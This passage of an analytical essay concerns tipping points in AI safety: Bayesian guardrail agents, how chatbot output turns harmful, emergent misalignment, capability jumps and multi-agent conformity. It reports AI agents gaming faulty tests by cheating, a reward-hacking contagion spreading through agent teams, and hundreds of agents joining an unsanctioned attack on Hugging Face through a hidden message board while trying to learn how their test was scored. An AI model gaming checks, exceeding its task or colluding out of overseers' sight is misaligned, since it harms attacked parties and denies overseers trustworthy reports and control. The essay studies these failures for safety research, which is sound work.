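They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking approaches zero. These results require the true theory and the mentor's policy to be on the agent's lists, and they don't bound how long this takes.

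Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design and add a rate. Their agent averages over its theories instead of taking the worst case. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the theories allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number (and not a steepness bound). An agent that has become used to rewards near 1 has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose. If its theories together give an action a probability q of bringing −L for ever, the action's value is at most

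1 − (L + 1) · q.

When q is Step's weight of 1.3 percent and L is 150, this value is below −1. The agent then chooses another action, or a mentor takes over if no action has a value above −1.

The safety result has no failure probability. If L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent never causes E before a mentor has. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E from the record of actions and observations, and C is a fixed constant. The paper assumes that the true environment is among the agent's theories, but only the performance proof uses this assumption. The safety proof requires a prior broad enough that every theory that fits the record has a copy that becomes disastrous when E happens. This is an advance on the harm bound, which may not hold if the true theory is missing.

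If the shortest program that recognizes a catastrophe is 100 bytes (800 bits) long, L has to exceed 10²⁴⁰. The bound on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to L, so with L that large, the bound would allow a handover at every step of any conceivable deployment.

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that a takeover begins at a given step falls as t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps so far, while takeovers slowly get longer. If the agent values each reward 1 percent less than one received a step earlier, the formulas imply that after a million steps the chance is 1 percent and each takeover lasts about 230 steps. A mentor would then still be in control about 70 percent of the time. After a billion steps, the share would be about 26 percent. The share of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor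 shrinks toward zero, but slowly.

### Is the truth on the list?

The requirement that the prior include the true theory has drawn the sharpest criticism. According to the forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, the harm bound guarantees nothing if the prior omits the true theory, and checking that the prior includes it would require the same knowledge of the world that the guarantee was supposed to replace.

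The charge of circularity is partly right. A developer can include a theory without knowing that it is true, and in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes a prior that includes every hypothesis, with a weight that halves for each extra bit needed to write it down. He argues that such a prior would contain the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one that humans could conceive by combining existing ideas. A step function takes few bits to describe, so this prior does not exclude cliffs. But a true theory that takes 30 bits more than its simplest rival starts with about a billionth of the rival's weight. The guardrail keeps that theory only if α is smaller still, and it then also keeps many other theories, many of them alarming, so a broad prior answers the charge of circularity but makes the guardrail more cautious.

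Bengio and colleagues also point out that, with independent data, if the true theory is missing, the weight settles on the theories closest to it. This helps with ordinary prediction but not with an untested cliff, because closeness is measured on the data, and Flat fits data from below 7 exactly as well as the truth does. They give an example of misleading confidence in which a coin is fair, but the only two theories with any prior weight are equally biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails. As the tosses continue, the system becomes almost certain of one false theory, then of the other, and keeps switching for ever.

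The latest proposal from Bengio's group leaves the question open. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system trained to estimate the averaged Bayesian probability of any statement, including statements about harm, and never rewarded for the effects of its answers. They argue that this training is very unlikely to produce dangerous hidden goals. But they measure safety against the Bayesian estimate, not actual outcomes, and say that whether the estimate is adequate is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". The paper also assumes that the mechanisms behind future events have already operated in the past. A lake about to turn murky for the first time satisfies this assumption because its physics and biology have not changed, yet records from its clear years may contain hardly any sign of the threshold.

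*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit behind the proposal, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Failing to predict a tipping point for lack of evidence would be such a mistake.

### Computation and usefulness

None of these methods is ready for a powerful AI system. Bengio and colleagues could calculate the weights exactly for 1,024 theories, but not for a realistic list, and finding the set of theories to keep is even harder. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is intractable except with very simple sets of theories. No computer can run Golden Handcuffs exactly, even in principle.

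The main reply is that neural networks could learn to approximate the weights in advance and then answer quickly. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, adds that these estimates improve with more computing power, so safety could grow along with capability. That would be valuable, but it only brings the estimate closer to the exact Bayesian answer. In the dial example the answer was already exact, and more computing would not have put Step back on the list. Bengio also acknowledges that approximation creates a new danger, since the agent that proposes actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

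His more promising suggestion for tipping points is to look for bounds that need only partial theories. People often warn about what could go wrong without having a complete theory of the world. For example, the warning "there may be a threshold just above 7" would be enough to stop the operator. Nobody has yet proved a bound of this kind.

In reply to the concern about excessive caution, Cohen and Hutter argue that a pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor without doing anything unfamiliar. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. They also argue that people often overlook patterns that the evidence makes 99 percent certain, and that an agent with β = 0.99 would exploit them. This seems plausible, but the safety theorem may require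 a β far closer to 1, as with the figure of 0.9999995, and the case that the agent would be useful is much weaker at such values.

Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If E is an achievement beyond every mentor's ability, the agent may never reach it. They suggest using more adventurous mentors whose safety has been formally verified. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

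A less drastic way for a developer to reduce caution is to give sudden jumps less prior weight where they are rare. This requires evidence of how often such jumps have occurred in comparable systems.

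## Abrupt change in single AI models

Researchers have looked for sudden changes in individual AI models during a conversation, during training, and between model generations. The evidence is uneven, and several apparent jumps are steep but continuous changes or measurement artefacts.

### How an answer could turn harmful

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have derived a formula for when a language model's output turns from acceptable to harmful. The formula describes an attention head, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one.

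A transformer represents pieces of text as vectors, or lists of numbers. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and it is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) consider a harmless prompt A, acceptable content B and harmful content D.

1. It takes the dot product of the latest item with every item so far, and gives exponentially more weight to items with larger dot products.
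2. It uses these weights to calculate an average c of all the items so far.
3. The model produces whichever item has the largest dot product with c.

Harmful content therefore appears once c·D exceeds c·B. If the prompt has a larger dot product with B than with D, the answer begins with B. Each new B then pulls the average towards B, which ought to keep the answer acceptable. But if D is a longer vector than B and points in a similar direction, B·D can be larger than B·B. In that case, the more the average resembles B, the more it favours D. The number of acceptable items before the answer tips is

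n* = (A·B − A·D) · exp(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B) · exp(B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number. The numerator is the prompt's pull towards B, and the denominator is the push towards D from each B that the model produces.

In one example, A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The formula gives 2.65, so the model produces three Bs and then switches to D.

| Output so far | c·D − c·B | Next item |
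|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.143 | B |
| B | −0.037 | B |
| BB | −0.009 | B |
| BBB | +0.004 | D |
| BBBD | +0.085 | D |

The difference in the middle column changes gradually until the switch. The output jumps because the model always picks the leader, however small the lead, much as a multiple-choice score jumps when the right option overtakes a wrong one. After the switch, the first D enters the average and makes D's lead more than twenty times larger, and this feedback keeps the model producing D.

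Chatbots usually choose their output with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. If the model chooses only between B and D at temperature τ, the chance of D is 1/(1 + exp(−lead/τ)), where the lead is the difference in the middle column. The slope of this curve never exceeds 1/(4τ), so the chance of harmful output has a finite steepness bound at any temperature above zero. With τ = 0.01, the bound is 25, and the chance of D after one, two and three Bs is 2.5, 29 and 59 percent. With τ = 1, the bound is 0.25, but the chance of D is 46 percent at the first step, so the high temperature removes the jump by making harmful output likely from the start.

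The prompt also affects n*. For the prompt ACCA, where C is unrelated to both B and D, n* rises from three to six. The two Cs add nothing to the numerator, and the second A causes the whole delay.

For a single attention head that always picks the leader, the formula is essentially exact. Commercial models have many layers, each with many heads, as well as other components, and for these models the formula is an approximation that needs testing.

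### From toy models to deployed chatbots

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) report the first systematic test, which used six open models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a modest phone. For each topic, they wrote six acceptable phrases and six harmful ones. They averaged each model's internal vectors for each set to obtain B and D, then predicted whether harmful output would come at once or after some acceptable output.

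The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always predicting "at once" would have been right in 13. If each of the formula's forecasts had that same 72 percent chance of being right, it would still get 16 or more right about 9 percent of the time, so the evidence that it adds anything is modest. When Johnson and Huo resampled the phrases, the uncertainty was often too large to tell whether a prompt favoured B or D. The method also mistook acceptable sentences such as "The Earth is not flat" for harmful ones, because a model's vectors for a sentence and its negation lie close together.

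*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, which brought the total to 19 correct forecasts out of 21. A forecast counts as correct if it gets right whether the model tips immediately or later, even if it gets the step wrong. The significance test compares this score with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always predicting that the model will tip immediately.

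A test of the exact step used an artificial model, a single complete transformer block with random variations. The simple formula predicted a switch at step 4. Across 50 versions of the block, the switch came at step 5.1 on average, and at exactly step 5 in 40 of them. The agreement is close, but the attention part of each block was the simple head plus a little random noise. The experiment shows that the mechanism can survive the extra components, but it does not show that the mechanism governs a trained model.

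The same paper measured c·(D − B) at each layer of Pythia-12B for the question of whether the Earth is flat. The value was briefly negative in the early layers, favouring the acceptable answer, then rose steadily and ended about 405 times as large as in the early layers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", it grew only 25-fold. The preference for a harmful answer thus seems to build up gradually inside the model, even if the text a user sees changes from one sentence to the next.

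Temperature had a less orderly effect in a real model than in the formula above. Johnson and Huo varied it in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The output was irregular at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.2, got stuck repeating itself at 0.3 and 0.4, and was noisy at 0.5. Testing only 0.2 and 0.5 would have missed the repetitive range between them.

For deployed chatbots the evidence is indirect, because outsiders cannot read the vectors needed for the formula. Johnson and Huo cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In one, 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts were harmful. In another, testers gradually escalated conversations about violent attacks with ten chatbots, and the rate of harmful responses ranged from 31 percent for Claude to 100 percent for Perplexity. The formula fits several features of these results, such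 as responses becoming more severe as a conversation goes on, but other explanations fit them too. Johnson and Huo also calculated which way eight of the ChatGPT prompts should lean and were right every time. They used Pythia-12B's vectors, so the result depends on how closely the two models resemble each other.

Their largest test uses 207,443 chatbot responses from 3,278 conversations, which researchers at Stanford collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Eleven months before the collection appeared, Johnson and Huo had published three predictions:

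- A conversation's share of undesirable content should predict the next response better than its length does.
- An undesirable message from the user should have a strong immediate effect.
- Undesirable responses should tend to persist.

The data support all three. The odds ratio, which is 1 for a factor that makes no difference, was 4.7 for the share of earlier undesirable content, 2.7 for an undesirable message just before the response, and 1.04 for length. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why these conversations went wrong.

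However, the test cannot show that the conversations crossed a threshold. It uses only the labels attached to messages, not the chatbots' internal vectors. The same pattern could appear without a threshold if each undesirable message slightly raised the chance of another. The measured persistence is also fairly weak. The correlation between the labels of consecutive responses was 0.09, compared with −0.07 after the researchers shuffled the order. If chatbots stayed in a harmful state once they entered it, the correlation should be much closer to 1, unless the labels are very noisy.

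### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training can also change a model's behaviour quickly. In an early demonstration, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards in simulated tasks. In a traffic task, the true goal was short journeys, but one reward measured the cars' average speed. A sufficiently capable agent learned to keep cars from merging onto a motorway, so the traffic already there moved fast while other cars waited. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but did worse at the true goal, in some cases sharply worse beyond a certain level of capability.

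This may be another case in which a gradual change determines which of two options is more rewarding. As an agent becomes more skilled, the reward from a harmful strategy may slowly rise above the reward from an honest one. An agent that always uses the more rewarding strategy will switch completely once the harmful one is even slightly more rewarding.

The best-known sudden change in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. *Emergent misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, while training on matched control data did not. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with a very small addition to a model and reported a sharp transition between the aligned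 and misaligned states.

Such a transition would matter for the smoothness assumption, because a few more training examples could turn a safe model into a dangerous one. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust the transition is. They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also ran the opposite sequence.

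At regular intervals, the researchers asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

The misbehaviour did appear, and at first it seemed easy to remove. Training on 40 safe examples eliminated most of it, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky answers again. This looked like hysteresis, with brief safe training giving lasting protection.

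But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made them about equally long, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. The speed and apparent permanence of the recovery had depended mostly on answer length. A developer who relied on the first result would have greatly overestimated how well safe training protects a model.

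Rao and colleagues also looked for the internal transition that Turner and colleagues had reported. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the unchanged model, and tracked the direction these weights moved. A sharp turn would suggest that the model's internal workings were being reorganized. They found one at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misbehaviour and did not recur in later phases. The weights changed direction repeatedly whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

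This is good evidence against using the sharp turn as a general sign of misalignment, but weaker evidence against a sudden change in behaviour. Rao and colleagues caution that emergent misalignment may still be real, and they studied only one model, mainly with one data set. Their measurements also can't show whether the onset was a jump or a steep slope, because they tested behaviour only at intervals and used a cut-off of 30, so a fall in score from 31 to 29 completely changes an answer's classification. Many emergent abilities looked smooth once they were measured on a continuous scale, but Rao and colleagues point out that alignment still has no continuous, well-calibrated measure.

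### Sudden learning in small transformers

Stronger evidence of abrupt change in training comes from small models that learn artificial tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews work on grokking, a delayed form of learning that Power and colleagues discovered in small networks trained on arithmetic with remainders. The networks first memorized the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly began to answer new examples correctly.

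Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel later explained a case of grokking mathematically. In their model of a simple two-layer network, memorizing the examples and learning the rule are competing stable states, like the two states of the lake. As conditions change, the state in which the network has learned the rule becomes the preferred one, and the network jumps to it. Their model and simulations also show hysteresis. Because this account gives a mechanism for the abrupt change, the change is much less likely to be an artefact of scoring, but a two-layer network is far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

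Hong and Hong's own experiment comes closer to language. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on a small sample of Shakespeare, one character at a time, and tracked the length, variety and correctness of the words it produced. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same early stage of training, when the model went from producing random fragments to producing coherent words. The standard training and validation loss curves did not show the change.

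The simultaneous changes persuaded Hong and Hong that the model had really reorganized itself. But word counts can make a gradual improvement in spelling look abrupt, as all-or-nothing scoring did with arithmetic. If errors in different letters are independent, raising the accuracy per letter from 50 to 90 percent raises the share of correct five-letter words from 3 to 59 percent. The measures also all depend on the same words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. The experiment shows that a smooth loss curve can hide a rapid change in output, but it leaves open whether the change was a jump.

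### A step up between model generations

The clearest candidate for a jump between generations is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report for the model, describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general capability index, the company's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had followed a straight line, gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

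Opus 4.6 had come out two months earlier. If its score was on the trend line, the best score rose by about 8 points in those two months, compared with about 2 points at the usual rate. A tester who used the old slope to predict progress would have underestimated it by a factor of three to four.

But Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the line, within the margin of error. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. If he is right, part of the jump comes from plotting scores against time. Plotted against model size, the scores might follow a smooth curve, with Mythos Preview some distance to the right of the smaller models.

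A single point above a trend line cannot show whether progress has jumped once or become permanently faster. Anthropic's April estimates of the speed-up depended on when it assumed the trend had changed. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6. Whether progress has jumped or sped up matters for testing schedules. After a one-off jump, the safety margin is smaller, but the old interval between tests still covers the same amount of new progress. At 13.6 points a year, for example, three months of progress is 3.4 points. If the slope became 2.5 times as steep, it would be 8.5 points, and the interval would have to shrink.

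Scores for the next models suggest a one-off jump. In June, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The old trend would produce about the same 2.4-point gain in two months, and Anthropic concluded that the model was on the old trend line, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump. The close match is partly luck, because each score has an uncertainty range of seven or eight points. But a continuing acceleration should have taken Mythos 5 farther above the line.

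Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July and, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, was the first Opus model on the higher line. The successor to Mythos 5 was also on that line in September, as the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes. The pattern may have changed again since then. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the figures Kaplan published in December, describes an unreleased model from November that scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and had a much lower pretraining loss. As with Mythos Preview in April, further models are needed to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope.

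Converting the gap into months makes it easier to understand, but does not resolve Lewis's objection that AI capability has no natural unit, because the conversion still assumes that a point near 160 represents as much improvement as a point near 130.

Individual tests can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model is scored on how much it speeds up the training of a small language model. In June, Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the results. Mythos Preview's published result was a 42-fold speedup, but on a fixed processor it achieved 61-fold. Mythos 5 achieved 70-fold, 14 percent better than the corrected figure but 64 percent better than the published one. On the same test, Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, apparently because it usually stopped after one round of improvements. Its best attempts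 came close to Opus 4.7's best, so it seems to have had the ability. A later model would appear to have made a leap if it simply kept trying.

A smooth general index can also hide a faster change in one skill. Anthropic asked its models to predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble properly. In some runs, it also gave them potentially misleading data from a different type of the virus. With this data, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse than they did without it, or worse than a standard prediction program. Mythos Preview did too, but to a lesser extent, and Mythos 5 remained stable. Anthropic sees this stability as a sign of better scientific judgment, which matters for assessing the risk of biological weapons. The smaller decline in Mythos Preview suggests a steep improvement over two generations, which could explain the results without a sudden jump.

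A company's estimate of danger can change while capability stays on trend. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's AI research was "in line with current trends". In the same document, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The capability trend had given no reason to expect this revision.

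### Faster progress across the industry

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the same question for the industry as a whole. The researchers fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, to earlier data on four measures of capability. They then compared how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those within the following six months.

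Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures: its own general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability. Two straight lines fitted the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

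The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works particularly well. Skills that are harder to check, which may include some dangerous ones, have not necessarily accelerated in the same way.

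The estimates also depend on the measure and the date of the break. Epoch AI's analysis found a 90 percent acceleration in its own index but only a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting six months later. The evidence for a steeper slope is good in mathematics and programming. The evidence for a jump is weaker, because companies introduced several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Together, these could have produced a rapid but continuous rise.

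### Which of these changes are irreversible

A change in a conversation is the easiest to undo, because a new conversation starts without the old text. Undoing it within the same conversation may be much harder. In the example with three Bs, suppose the model has gone on to produce three Ds. By the same rules, a user would have to add six more copies of the harmless prompt A before the model produced another B, and the model would then return to D immediately. As with the lake, restoring the original balance of the prompt is not enough.

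Resetting the conversation doesn't undo what a person has already done because of it. Advice that leads to a death is a catastrophe even if the chatbot gives a safe answer a minute later. A flaw in the model itself may also be hard to remove once people have their own copies. Johnson and Huo emphasize that models running offline on phones receive no patches, so a flaw persists as long as people keep using them.

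A developer who keeps earlier versions of a model can usually reverse changes made in training. Rao and colleagues left the original weights unchanged, so deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. Retraining a misaligned model is less certain to work, as the effect of answer length in their experiment shows. Both remedies require the developer to notice the problem first, and neither fixes copies that other people have already downloaded.

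A company can also withdraw a model that is more capable than it expected. This removes the danger only while no other available model has the same abilities, and that period may be short. Opus 5 matched the performance of Anthropic's Mythos-class models at half their price within four months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

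## Abrupt change among many AI agents and in society

A group of AI agents can tip if the agents influence one another strongly enough, even when each one responds smoothly to its surroundings.

### Smooth members, abrupt group

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents that all ran on the same language model. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, gave it a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and almost all the results fitted one formula. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is

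P = ½ · (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, which runs from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own leaning. Because tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, P never jumps as m changes, and the slope of P is at most β/2.

The group settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)], because the agents then give answers with the same balance they saw. A threshold can arise because each answer becomes part of what the other agents see. Suppose a small disturbance shifts the balance by 0.01. The agents' answers shift it by a further s × 0.01, then s² × 0.01, and so on, for a total of 0.01/(1 − s). The feedback doubles the disturbance if s is 0.5 and makes it ten times as large if s is 0.9. As s approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

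Since s can't exceed β, a group with β below 1 never tips. Its balance changes with h at a rate of at most β/(1 − β), which is 1 for β = 0.5 and 99 for β = 0.99. When β is 1 or more, there is no finite limit on how steeply the group's balance can change, although each agent's steepness is still bounded.

With β = 2, for example, raising h by 0.01 changes a single agent's probability by at most one percentage point if the other agents' opinions stay the same. But if h rises slowly in a group that favours the second opinion, support for the first climbs to about 15 percent as h reaches 0.27, then jumps to 99 percent. The old majority returns only when h falls to −0.27, so the group shows hysteresis, as the lake did.

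De Marzo and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B fell in the region with two stable states for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, they started groups with 95 percent of the agents holding the opinion that the model leaned against. Groups inside the predicted region tended to keep that majority, while those outside it shifted to the opinion the model favoured. For instance, groups of Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewable energy.

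The experiments support the mechanism well, but they show little about how often it would cause harm. The agents answered a bare question without discussing it, and nothing depended on the answer. Agents doing real work may follow the majority more weakly or more strongly. A developer could not find out by questioning one agent alone, because that gives some idea of h but none of β.

### A minority that flips the group

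In other groups, a few agents that never change their choice can overturn a custom everyone else follows. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested this with a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each choose a name, and both gain 100 points if the names match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few games and has no information about the wider group.

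Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared name without central direction. The researchers then introduced a committed minority that always used a different name. If the minority exceeded a critical share of the group, everyone switched to its name, while below that share the group settled into a mixture of the two names.

The critical share ranged from 2 percent with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, or one agent in a group of 48, to a majority of 67 percent with Llama-2-70b-Chat. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one name was so weak that the group abandoned it even without any committed agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10 to 40 percent and a laboratory experiment with people that found a threshold of 25 percent.

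The threshold also depended on which name the group already used, and this effect was hard to predict from single agents. In 10,000 first choices between the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents picked M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third game, they picked M 56 percent of the time because they reacted differently to equivalent histories of success and failure. Further games strengthened this preference until M became the more robust convention.

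The exact percentages are tentative. For most models, the researchers counted a flip only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The models are also several generations old, and they were making a harmless choice between two letters.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the critical share can also rise or fall as a group grows, and that in small groups it may vary a good deal between runs. Above a certain group size it settles at a stable value, which still depends on the model and on the two conventions. An earlier study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also found that large groups behave more predictably than small ones. A threshold measured with two dozen agents may therefore be a poor guide to a deployment with thousands, but a large enough test could be a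 good one.

### Does cheating spread through a threshold?

Cheating is closer to the behaviour that developers worry about. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

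Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of agents that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, and results for other models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

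Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no agent's work carried a label. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds.

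This is strong evidence of contagion, but it doesn't establish a critical share like the one in the naming game. To find such a share, an experimenter would have to plant different numbers of cheaters and check whether cheating dies out below a certain number and takes over above it. Every network had just one planted cheater. A separate experiment did vary the number of accepted cheats in the record, with these results for three models:

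| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. If agents had waited for a critical number of teammates to cheat, a single cheat would have made little difference.

Some of the cheating in the networks didn't come from copying. Each network had 191 agents whose behaviour was not fixed in advance, so the initial 11 percent was about 21 cheaters, yet only six agents could see the planted cheater's work. In a follow-up experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from zero to 14 percent. Cheating also depended on the problem, since no agent cheated on a second problem in the same kind of network.

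Contagion can also have a threshold, in the number of others that each cheater converts. In the simplest model of an epidemic, an outbreak dies away if each case causes 0.9 new ones on average. At 1.1 it eventually reaches about 18 percent of a large population, and at 1.5 about 58 percent. The final share rises steeply from zero but doesn't jump, so a finite L of about 2 is enough, whereas no finite L is enough for a group that tips by majority pressure.

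Contagion may still be a serious problem for someone relying on local generalization, because an agent may behave honestly with one shared record and cheat with another that differs in a single entry. Labelling the cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

The effect was easier to reverse by starting afresh. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

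### Mass joining in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents joined a real attack within a short time. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had begun to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then joined the attack, which targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

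The board had been active for more than two days before most agents turned to the attack. On 11 July, after one agent found an initial weakness and another confirmed it, hundreds abandoned other projects to take part. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined quickly, and later agents joined soon after arriving. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

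The change was fast enough to look like tipping, and social influence clearly contributed, since agents assigned work to one another and pressured those that hesitated. But a common cause could produce much of the same pattern. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one research model, many had impossible tasks, and they all learned of the same opportunity at about the same time. If each copy would have joined as soon as it heard of the opportunity, they would have joined together even without influencing one another, like the machines that share one threshold.

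Separating the two explanations would require comparing agents that had the same information but saw different numbers of others taking part. The incident offers no such comparison. It also doesn't show that most agents would join if they had the chance, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that reached the board had usually gone looking for a way to cheat.

METR had good access to the agents' messages and reasoning, but it relied heavily on AI systems to analyse millions of words and warns that these systems made errors. The finding of mass participation seems secure, though why any particular agent joined is less certain. The group also reached several goals that METR thinks a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, so tests of single agents may underestimate both what a group can do and what it is willing to do.

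### AI that speeds up AI research

Feedback can also run through the development of AI itself. If better AI makes research faster, and faster research produces better AI, progress may accelerate. A simple equation for this is

dA/dt = c · Aᵖ,

where A is the level of AI capability, t is time, c sets the initial speed, and p determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If AI contributes nothing to research, p is zero and progress is steady. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress.

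With A and c both equal to 1 at the start, the solution for p above 1 is

A = [1 − (p − 1) · t]^(−1/(p − 1)).

A becomes infinite when the expression in square brackets reaches zero, at t = 1/(p − 1). This happens at t = 10 for p = 1.1 and at t = 2 for p = 1.5. For p of 1 or less, A grows forever but stays finite at every date.

| p | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 9 | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
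| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 30 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 8,100 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 10 billion | At t = 10 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | – | At t = 2 |

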